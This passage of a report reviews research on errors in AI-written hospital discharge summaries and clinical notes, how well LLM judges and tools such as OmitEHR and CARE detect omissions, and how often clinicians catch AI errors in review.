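- **University of California, San Francisco, 100 stays.** Reviewers liked both versions equally but found more errors in the AI text. The average error was about as harmful in either version, so the AI summaries scored worse for total harm because they had more errors, at 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7 (*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025)).
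- **NYU, 100 stays.** Trainee doctors spent three minutes improving each summary before senior doctors compared them. The AI versions were more complete. The human versions were freer of invented or wrong statements in 26% of the comparisons and the AI versions in 9.5%, with no difference in the rest.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* found that clinicians also scored physicians' short handoff notes higher for patient safety than AI-written ones, at 4.50 versus 4.06 out of 5.

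Shemtob and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between summaries written by GPT-4 and those written by general practitioners. Reviewers identified 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries of 70 simulated patient records and 12 in the doctors' summaries. GPT-4 was less likely to omit something important, but the doctors' summaries received slightly higher overall ratings, partly because GPT-4 included more irrelevant information.

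The evidence does not show that either doctors or software generally write safer summaries. Software has an advantage when there is a lot to read, and the newest comparison is the most favorable to it. Even with equal error rates, doctors and software could make different kinds of errors. A tired doctor may forget Mrs. Tran's long-term medicines, but is much less likely than software to describe an examination that never took place.

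Clinicians' consultation notes also differ from what was said. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. These figures do not show that doctors write worse notes than AI scribes, because discrepancies in the doctors' and scribes' notes were counted by different standards. A good short note also leaves out much of what people said.

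### Why the error rates differ

Part of the difference is a matter of arithmetic. Pimenta (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reports hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. Doctors had checked 12,999 sentences from 450 AI notes, or about 29 per note. If hallucinations were spread at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

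If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination, about a third of notes could contain one. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same notes. Pimenta works for Tortus, which sells an AI scribe, and reporting errors per sentence makes any product look safer than reporting them per note.

The studies also differ in what they examined and how:

| Study | AI tool | What the researchers counted | Result |
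|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford pilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Physicians' reports on 100 discharge drafts | Omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20%, hallucinations in 2% |
| Kornblith | GPT-4 | Errors in summaries of 100 emergency visits | Omissions in 47%, hallucinations in 42%, inaccuracies in 10% |
| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Physicians' comments on 147 chart summaries | 46 on missing information, 5 on hallucinations |
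| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes, 2026 | Notes with at least one verified error | 31.3% of 565 notes |

The source of a note or summary determines what a reviewer can check. A scribe's note comes from one conversation, so a reviewer with the transcript can compare the two fact by fact. A discharge summary may draw on dozens of notes and should leave out most of what they contain, so whether a missing fact counts as an omission depends on what the reviewer thinks the next clinician needs.

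The severity threshold can change an error rate even more. Fox and colleagues had the same model review a sample of the proposed errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions to reject anything defensible and 79.0% under lenient instructions. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. The threshold may also explain why omissions made up only 23% of the errors in their study, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. A hospital learns little from comparing two vendors' error rates unless both vendors used the same standard.

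Most of the models in these studies are old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the models available in late 2026. Current models probably invent less and confuse dates less often. Omissions may decline more slowly, because even a better model has to infer what the reader needs. For example, the night nurse needs to see Mrs. Tran's blood thinner at the top of the page, even though it is a routine detail to the cardiologist who prescribed it.

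## Can software detect what an AI summary got wrong or left out?

Software finds false statements in AI summaries fairly well, but it misses most omissions. In a benchmark that Fox and colleagues released in August 2026, the best usable method caught 37% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound notes. This is a serious weakness because most studies find omissions more common than false statements.

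### Text-similarity scores

The oldest automated checks compare an AI summary with one that a person wrote about the same patient. ROUGE counts shared words, much as BLEU does for translations, but it measures how much of the human text reappears in the AI text:

ROUGE-N = (runs of N words that appear in both texts) / (runs of N words in the human text)

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that an AI summary shares with a human one, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs. If the human summary of Mrs. Tran's stay reads "Fell at home and hit her head, takes a blood thinner" (11 words) and the AI summary reads "Fell at home and hit her head" (seven words), ROUGE-1 is 7/11, or 0.64. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* treats anything above 0.4 as close to the human text, so this summary would pass even though it omits the blood thinner, which the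 night nurse most needs to know about. In a longer summary, the same omission would lower the score less.

Like the newer translation scores, BERTScore compares meaning, but it does so by pairing each word with the most similar word in the other text and averaging the similarities. As with those scores, a single negative barely changes the result, so "takes a blood thinner" scores as very similar to "takes no blood thinner". Scores also tend to fall in a narrow band, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, one of the best models scored 0.906, and a smaller one that the researchers did not consider good enough scored 0.890.

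The emergency handoff study, published in 2024, showed that such scores can be higher for the worse note. Researchers trained a Llama 2 model on 1,500 emergency admissions at a New York hospital and tested it on another 100. The AI notes scored higher than the physicians' notes on every automated measure, including ROUGE-2 (0.322 against 0.088) and BERTScore precision (0.859 against 0.796). Three emergency physicians then rated both versions for 50 patients. They gave the AI notes 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and the physicians' notes 4.36, and considered the AI notes slightly less safe.

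The automated comparison was biased toward the AI. The team had spent about 200 hours improving the handoff notes used for training and as the reference, so the model had learned to write like the reference. The physicians on duty had written more briefly, with more shortcuts and jargon. The physicians' ratings are more convincing because any bias would probably have favored the AI. The three raters had helped design the AI notes, and the first author works for a company, Abstractive Health. Llama 2 is long out of date, but a better model would not correct the flaw in the scores.

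These scores also require a human-written summary of the same stay for comparison, so a hospital cannot use them when AI writes the only summary.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can check AI-written text against the source alone. The hospital or vendor gives a language model the transcript or notes, the AI text and a prompt, which might be to check whether the source supports every statement and whether anything important is missing. The model returns a verdict or a score, for as little as half a cent per note.

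To test whether judges notice omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes with known omissions. For each consultation, they used a language model to list the facts in the transcript, had other models audit the list, and repaired a clinician's note until it contained the listed facts. They then made faulty copies of the repaired notes, each with a single error. The benchmark has 500 pairs of sound and faulty notes. The faulty note lacks a fact in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered fact in the other 202. They scored the judges on 495 of the pairs.

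The researchers compared eight judge designs, which varied in whether the prompt covered only unsupported statements or missing ones too, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it ran once or eight times. For each pair, they checked whether the judge scored the faulty note below the sound one, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

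In practice the judge is given one note, with no sound copy to compare it with, and the results are worse. The best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The two designs that used a yes/no question about missing facts flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the sound ones. Rewording the prompt and repeating the question mostly changed how many notes the judge flagged, without making it much better at distinguishing notes with an omission from sound ones.

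Composo, the evaluation-software company behind the study, benefits if ordinary judges look inadequate, and its researchers designed one of the methods they recommend. In their favor, they also tested the judge from their own production system, which scored 0.52 on omissions, and published their prompts and the benchmark verdicts. No clinician from outside the team has checked whether a good note needed the facts the researchers removed.

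A university group, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), found the same weakness when they tested LLM judges on chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. Their paper, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, used clinicians' annotations and criteria to decide which answers were incomplete. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the judges ranked them correctly 49% to 66% of the time. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons in only a quarter of cases. In one example, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge listed missing warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia. These results apply only indirectly to summaries, because a chatbot answer is not based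 on a patient's chart.

Results also depend on the model. Fox and colleagues ran most of their tests on one GPT model with its reasoning switched off to save time and money. A Gemini model, which can't run without reasoning, was also much worse at detecting omissions than other errors. But one design using Gemini caught about 20% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate below 4%, which no GPT design managed. Newer models will probably catch more.

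### Why omissions are hard to find, and what helps

Omissions are harder for a judge to catch than false statements because the summary contains no sentence to check. If Mrs. Tran's summary wrongly says she takes aspirin, the judge can search her notes for aspirin and find none. If the summary omits her blood thinner, it might still say that she fell, hit her head, had a clear scan and is staying overnight, which reads like a complete account.

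In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found the same problem outside medicine. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave language models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed lines and wrong guesses. When the researchers instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, all three models they tried scored about 99 at finding them.

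The researchers suggest that models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism that relates one piece of text to another, has nothing to connect to in a gap. This is a hypothesis, but a further test supports it. When the researchers put a placeholder in each gap, scores rose by about 36% on average. A hospital can't add placeholders, because it would need to know where the gaps are. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may struggle to notice when a summary omits a single drug.

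Replacing the open question with many specific ones does help. In Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact pipeline, a model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without seeing the note. Another model removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest by severity. The software then checks the note for each fact and flags the note if any critical fact is absent. For Mrs. Tran, the list would include "takes a blood thinner", and the judge would only have to decide whether the summary mentions it.

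The researchers tested the parts of this method separately on 151 held-out pairs. An ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, and checking each fact separately raised it to 0.79. Letting the ordinary judge reason at length also helped, but it reached only 0.70 even with the list.

Averaging these answers can hide an omission, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. Sound notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At the same false alarm rate, the rule about critical facts caught 21% of the held-back notes with omissions, while averaging the same answers caught 8%.

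A cheaper method does everything in one prompt. The researchers had used software to repeatedly rewrite the prompt for a judge model, and the best-performing version told the model to list the facts and then check each one. When allowed to reason, the model gave most sound notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

### What would happen to 1,000 notes?

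Suppose a clinic's ambient scribe writes 1,000 notes and 300 of them omit an important fact. The 300 is an assumption, since published omission rates vary widely. With the single prompt, the clinic would catch about 111 of those notes (300 × 0.369) and wrongly flag about 43 of the other 700 (700 × 0.062).

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Notes with an omission caught (of 300) | Notes with an omission missed | Sound notes flagged (of 700) |
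|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary scoring judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 25 | 275 | 46 |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | 111 | 189 | 43 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 74 | 226 | 19 |

Most of the flags from the two better methods are right: 111 of 154 for the single prompt (72%) and 74 of 93 for the pipeline (80%). But a clinician can't safely assume that a note without a flag is complete. The single prompt leaves 846 notes unflagged, and 189 of them (22%) still omit something important, which is only modestly better than the 30% the clinic started with.

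If omissions were rarer, the flags would be less reliable. If only 50 notes in 1,000 were faulty, the single prompt would correctly flag about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 59 sound notes. About three in four flags would be false alarms, and clinicians might reasonably start to ignore the flags.

The pipeline catches fewer omissions than the single prompt, but each flag includes the missing fact and a quote from the transcript. A clinician can act on "blood thinner not mentioned" in seconds. The single prompt gives only a score below 10, so the clinician has to reread the note against its source. The pipeline costs about $450 for the 1,000 notes and the single prompt about $46. Both methods do better on omissions graded critical, which should include failing to mention a blood thinner after a head injury. The pipeline detects 40% of critical omissions and the single prompt 59%.

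The rates in the table come from notes with one planted error. Real notes are messier, and the thresholds did not work as well when Fox and colleagues tried the methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The single prompt caught 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission but also flagged 44% of those with no confirmed error. At those rates, it would catch 255 faulty notes among the clinic's 1,000 and flag 309 sound ones. The actual false alarm rate may be lower, because some of the notes counted as sound probably had omissions that nobody had confirmed. After the researchers reset its threshold on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32% with 5% false alarms. The pipeline, whose threshold they did not reset, caught 52% with 22% false alarms. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold on its own notes, and someone would have to check which of those were sound.

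Both methods nearly always failed to detect when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. Suppose Mrs. Tran's medication list omits her blood thinner, but a line under "Assessment" says that the doctor ordered a scan because she takes one. The software finds the drug in the note and raises no flag. A nurse who reads only the medication list before giving Mrs. Tran her evening tablets will not see the drug.

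The pipeline is also poor at detecting false statements, because adding one to a summary leaves all the listed facts in place. A hospital that used it would need a separate check for hallucinations.

### Which facts belong in a summary?

A consultation note should contain most of the important facts from a short conversation, but a discharge summary should leave out most of the hospital chart, which can run to hundreds of sentences. Someone or something has to decide which facts matter before software can find an omission.

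OmitEHR, the omission detector from Lin and colleagues, learns what matters from clinicians' past summaries. It defines the possible omissions in an AI summary B as

O(B) = TopK(S; f_sal) ∩ {s in S : f_cov(s, B) = 0}

S is the set of sentences in the patient's notes. For each sentence, f_sal estimates the probability that a clinician would include its content in a summary, and TopK keeps the K sentences with the highest probability, where K is set to 100. A language model then supplies f_cov, which is 2 for content the AI summary states directly, 1 for content it reflects indirectly and 0 for content it omits. The symbol ∩ means a sentence must meet both conditions.

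Because the language model checks only 100 sentences, the cost hardly depends on the length of the chart. A check took less than 20 seconds on average and cost 3 to 13 cents, depending on the model. Having a language model rate the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much.

In a blinded review, two clinicians then assessed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one of them confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates as clinically meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71. For the version that used a language model to rate every sentence, the figures were 83 and 17. Clinicians' past choices therefore seem to be a better guide to importance than a language model's ratings, at least at this one medical center.

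In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these summaries and also the drafts in the Stanford pilot, where physicians reported omissions in only 25% of drafts. Different prompts may explain part of the difference, but the pilot physicians may also have overlooked many omissions that nobody pointed out to them. It is also possible that the two clinicians checking OmitEHR's findings confirmed omissions too readily. They did not know the patients, they saw a short AI-written explanation with each candidate omission, and the researchers did not include unimportant sentences to test whether the clinicians would reject them.

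The review shows how many of OmitEHR's suggestions were right, but not how many omissions it missed. To count those, clinicians would have had to read whole charts of about 580 sentences each. OmitEHR also learns from the summaries clinicians write. If doctors at a hospital often leave out long-term medicines, the model will rank those medicines low, and Mrs. Tran's blood thinner may never reach the coverage check.

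MedFactEval, the three-fact test that Grolleau and colleagues used to compare Stanford summaries, leaves the decision to a physician. The researchers checked its panel of ten language models by comparing the panel's votes with the majority view of seven physicians. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sides agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On summaries by GPT-4o, the panel scored 0.81, while individual physicians averaged 0.67 against the other six. The panel could therefore judge whether a given fact was present about as reliably as a physician could. This fits the finding that listing the facts first helps.

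MedFactEval checks only for the three facts. If the ward doctor names the fall, the scan result and the follow-up appointment, a summary that omits the blood thinner can still get a full score. The check would catch that omission only if she had remembered to name the blood thinner, though it could then protect the night nurse and the family doctor, who might not know about the drug. Naming the facts for each patient takes time, so the method is easier to use for comparing AI tools on a fixed set of charts than for checking every summary on a busy ward.

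Neither OmitEHR nor MedFactEval can guarantee a limit on the share of errors it misses. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to provide one. They had GPT-5 label the errors in a set of sample summaries, using human-written summaries as a guide to what mattered. A cheaper model then scored every sentence, and the software set the flagging thresholds to keep the expected rate of missed errors below their chosen target of 15%.

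For hallucinations, the target limits how often a summary contains one that the software did not flag. If the hospital has n sample summaries and the software misses at least one hallucination in m of them, the threshold must satisfy

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 350 sample summaries, m can be at most 51. The higher m is, the more sentences the software has to flag. In tests on five collections of documents, ranging from radiology reports to research articles, the software flagged 8% to 24% of the summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinated ones.

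For omissions, the target limits the average share that the software fails to show the reviewer. CARE shows a source sentence if it scores high enough for both importance and absence from the summary. It found 89% to 92% of the labeled omissions, but on long records it showed 62% to 72% of all the source sentences. In one set of hospital discharge summaries, that was about 236 of 359 sentences per patient. A doctor who has to read two-thirds of the record to check a summary gains little from the summary. On short documents, CARE showed 26% to 29% of the sentences, which is more manageable.

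The guarantee also applies only to the average document, so it doesn't cover Mrs. Tran's summary in particular or patients with limited English proficiency as a group. It holds only if the hospital's documents resemble the samples, and it depends on GPT-5's labels for what counts as an omission. With clinicians' labels for 15 consultation notes instead, CARE missed an average of 7% of the omissions one clinician identified and 21% of those another identified.

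Three clinicians tried CARE in 75 reviews, with its flags shown in about half. Without the flags, they noticed 50% of the labeled omissions. With the flags, either the clinician or CARE identified 79%, and the reviews took no longer. But the 79% includes omissions that CARE flagged and the clinician ignored. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60%, and the increase from 50% could be due to chance. According to an automated check, their edits removed about as many omissions with the flags as without. Bedi and colleagues therefore showed that CARE can show reviewers more omissions, but not that it improves the final summary.

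### What comparison with the chart cannot reveal

LLM judges, the fact-by-fact pipeline, OmitEHR and CARE all use the transcript or chart as the standard for what is true. If nobody recorded Mrs. Tran's blood thinner, or if it appears only in a letter that neither the summarizer nor the check reads, the AI summary can omit the drug and still match its source, which gives these tools no basis for flagging the omission. MedFactEval is a partial exception because a physician can name a fact that the chart lacks, but only if she already knows it.

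Errors in the chart cause the opposite problem. Suppose an old note says that Mrs. Tran stopped her blood thinner in the spring, and nobody recorded that her cardiologist restarted it. If a summary says she takes no blood thinner, a hallucination check will pass it because the chart supports it. Grolleau and colleagues warn that records can be outdated, and staff make this worse when they copy old text into new notes. An outdated statement in six notes may look better supported than a correction in one.

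A check may even flag correct information. If the night nurse asks Mrs. Tran through an interpreter, learns that Mrs. Tran took her blood thinner that morning and adds this to the summary, nothing in the chart supports the new line. Software that looks for unsupported statements would flag it as a possible hallucination. The nurse can keep the line and record its source only if the hospital's system lets her overrule the flag.

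## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review AI drafts?

Clinicians catch some errors in AI drafts and miss many others, depending partly on the kind of error. In a simulation with American primary care physicians, the average participant missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. In a trial at a pediatric emergency department, clinicians removed most of the statements the software had made up but overlooked most of the abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

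### Faulty replies to patients

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which 20 practicing physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained an error. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and that only one physician corrected all four.

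Two drafts contained factual mistakes: a misspelled drug name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two left out information the patient urgently needed. One did not flag the signs of a possible blood clot, and the other attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis error.

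Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the draft. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

The physicians caught the omissions about as often as the factual mistakes. Fox and colleagues suggest from this that omissions are especially hard for LLM judges, not for reviewers in general. The simulation can't settle this, because it had only two errors of each kind. Physicians could also spot both omissions using the patient's message and ordinary medical knowledge. But to notice that a summary of Mrs. Tran's stay left out a blood thinner, a doctor would have to know about the drug from her or from the chart.

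Replies to patients resemble handoffs in that a busy clinician receives a fluent draft and decides whether to pass it on. Checking a handoff against a whole chart is harder than checking a message of a few lines. But a doctor who writes a discharge summary has usually treated the patient and may remember what the draft left out. The two-thirds figure shows that review can fail badly, but it does not estimate how often review fails on a ward.

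### Tests on discharge documents

The pediatric trial is closer to a handoff and took place in real care. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial compared 58 sets of discharge papers drafted by a language model with 59 that staff assembled from templates. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations.

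A doctor may notice an invented statement because she doesn't remember writing or saying it. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be harder to notice because it replaces something she did write with another plausible medical term. For example, "MS" in a cardiologist's note may mean mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but "multiple sclerosis" would also look normal in a list of diagnoses.

None of the errors that reached the final medical records was rated as serious. But only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as one in 20.

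*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a test at a South Korean hospital. Six emergency physicians wrote notes on 50 cases and later edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed the false description, but the least experienced left it in.

The drafts also contained six omissions. The physicians had left the same items out of their own notes 58% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. That may be right, but physicians also forget to include important information.

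The physicians' edits also appear to have cut some useful content. Independent raters scored the edited notes at 4.23 out of 5 for completeness and the unedited AI drafts at 4.34, according to the urgent care journal JUCM. Notes written without AI scored lowest, at 4.03.

In the study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians working without software flags noticed 70%, 63% and 20% of the labeled omissions. They removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. Conditions for review were good, since the clinicians were co-authors of the study, knew they were looking for errors and had the source text. Part of the shortfall may reflect disagreement about what matters, because only 15% of the sentences they highlighted as missing matched the labels.

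### How much do clinicians say they check?

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, conducted between January and March 2026. Of the 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, most of them through ChatGPT. They used it mainly for letters and discharge summaries, and 62.5% also used it to translate documents.

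On average, these regular users said they checked 70% of the outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Almost two-thirds had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

The other 30% does not necessarily reflect carelessness. Stoiacovici and colleagues caution that experienced users may concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong and skim the rest, and that the survey cannot distinguish this from complacency. The survey also doesn't show that unchecked text entered the record unchanged. Selective checking makes sense for doses, dates and drug names, where a mistake is likely and dangerous. It does not work at all for omissions, and it works less well if clinicians misjudge where the errors are, as the abbreviations in the pediatric trial suggest they sometimes do.

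The true rate of checking may be lower than 70%, because people tend to overstate their own diligence. The survey also did not distinguish between reading a draft line by line and comparing each line with the chart.

Users who trusted AI more checked less of its output. Users who had encountered a serious error checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who had not. Encountering an error may have made people more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors.

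### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated this in radiologists, who rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

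In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes evidence of this kind as a signal rather than proof because it comes from single or limited studies. The evidence also concerns images rather than written summaries. A radiologist can see the whole mammogram and judge it without the AI's suggestion, whereas a ward doctor reading a summary usually cannot see the notes behind it. But reading a mammogram requires a judgment that a suggestion can sway, while a dose in a summary either matches the chart or does not. The size of the effect in the experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often clinicians accept a wrong summary.

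Automation bias also occurs in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

People who tend to defer to a machine may still do better with it than without it, if it is right often enough for its help to outweigh the harm from errors they fail to overrule. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readings. The workload fell by 44%.

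### The London case

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, though he did not have diabetes. The next day, a nurse taking a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his record together (Nolan, 2025, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, *Fortune*).

They found a summary by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health that helps general practices process incoming documents. The summary dated from around the time the man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed medicines with doses, but did not mention tonsillitis. It gave the hospital's name and address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

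A staff member had reviewed the summary and noticed that it was wrong. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the health service, said the reviewer was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. He called this a one-off human error. Another health service employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

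Both explanations can be true, because the reviewer made the slip and the software allowed staff to file a draft that someone had already started correcting. A safer system would withdraw the original draft as soon as a reviewer changed it, or require confirmation before adding a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record. The reviewer noticed the error and the original was still filed, so a hospital cannot judge its review process only by whether staff notice errors.

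### Why careful reading is not enough

Older speech-recognition software often made errors that were easy to spot because the text was awkward or garbled, and the doctor who had just dictated the words was well placed to notice them. *For the record*, a review of clinical dictation and AI scribes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

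Language models' errors rarely look wrong on the page. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, described a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The AI scribe wrote that she was a vegetarian. Andrews explains in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that subtle mistakes like this are hard to catch in routine review. "Vegetarian" is a common entry in medical notes, so only someone who remembers the conversation can tell that it is false.

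Reviewers miss more errors when they are short of time or have just seen a run of good drafts. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Better software could make reviewers even less vigilant, but it would probably still be safer overall. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error and reviewers miss the error in two-thirds of those drafts. About 13% of documents would then go out with an error. If a better model reduced the share of faulty drafts to 5%, only 4% of documents would go out with an error, even if reviewers missed 80% of the faulty drafts. However, the remaining errors would be harder to find, and reviewers would contribute less to safety than the hospital might assume.

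Whether clinicians check the source record also matters. A doctor approving a discharge summary usually has the draft on screen and has to click through several screens to reach the notes. She can judge whether the draft is plausible without opening them, but a summary that omits a patient's blood thinner can still be plausible. Rereading it won't reveal the omission, so Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend checking the draft against the source record.

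### What would full review cost?

For translations, full review can be quick and effective. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (2025), Brewster, Tse and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o translate 20 discharge instructions from a children's hospital into six languages, then had professional linguists correct the results. Corrected translations took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 minutes for a professional translation from scratch. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers, who did not know how each version was made, rated the corrected ones as good or better overall. They preferred the corrected version 46.5% of the time and the fully human one 28.4% of the time.

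A linguist can find omissions in a translation by comparing it with the source line by line, because every source sentence should have a counterpart. Summaries are harder to check this way because most of the sentences missing from them were left out correctly.

The time saved also depends on the language and on how thoroughly the linguist works. The machine's Armenian drafts were poor, and linguists took 11.2 minutes to correct them. This saved little time, but the corrected versions were better than the professional translations. The Somali drafts were also poor, but linguists spent only 3.9 minutes correcting them, and the results were still less accurate and less fluent than the professional translations. The Somali linguists may have accepted too much of the machine's text. The study did not include Vietnamese, and it measured average quality, not whether any dangerous errors remained.

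Summaries take much longer to check. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians without flags took 11.4 minutes per document, or 8.4 seconds per source sentence. The estimates below assume the same pace on longer records.

| Review task | Length of source | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an AI translation (Brewster and colleagues) | About 75 words | 7.1 minutes, measured |
| Editing an AI scribe's note (*For the record*) | One consultation | 4.5 minutes, measured in simulations |
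| Checking a summary against a hospital record of average length in one of Bedi and colleagues' collections | 359 sentences | About 50 minutes, estimated |
| Checking a summary against a chart of the length in Lin and colleagues' study | 580 sentences | About 80 minutes, estimated |

A doctor who knows the patient would skip much of the record and finish sooner. But a full check of one long record could still take up all of the 26 minutes a day that regular users in the Romanian survey estimated AI saved them.

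Even short drafts can take up more time than they save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient conversations in which researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI reply than writing their own. At a New York health system, 75 professionals used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received. The software had drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a response, which added to the burden of review, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). A hospital can therefore save review time by asking for fewer drafts.

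### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Linked citations, like those in Duke's Scout, help reviewers check stated claims but can't reveal omissions. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested them with medical summaries that contained real GPT-4 hallucinations, but most of the 21 participants were patients. A patient reading her own note has more time and motivation to follow links than a doctor with a ward full of summaries. Links might have exposed the false diabetes in the London summary, since the hospital letter would have contained nothing to support it.

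**Fact checklists** address omissions by telling the reviewer what to look for. A short list for Mrs. Tran's ward might cover drugs that affect clotting, allergies, pending test results and follow-up appointments. The reviewer must look up each answer in the chart. If she fills in the list from the draft, she will find no blood thinner there, write "none" and feel more confident in a summary that is wrong.

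Writing down the essential facts before opening the draft may help clinicians. Sánchez proposes that clinicians similarly form their own view of a diagnosis before consulting the software, but presents this as a framework, not a tested method. Software such as OmitEHR can also suggest the essential facts, but neither Lin and colleagues nor Bedi and colleagues showed that such suggestions improved the final summaries.

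Warnings that AI makes mistakes help only a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people sorted images of fictitious tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. In the first, with 175 students, telling participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. In the third, the warning had some benefit, but people who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone. The task was easy without help, so the result may not apply to checking a draft against a long chart, but a hospital should not expect much from a warning banner above the draft. Training may not be enough either, since Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians who had been trained in how AI works.

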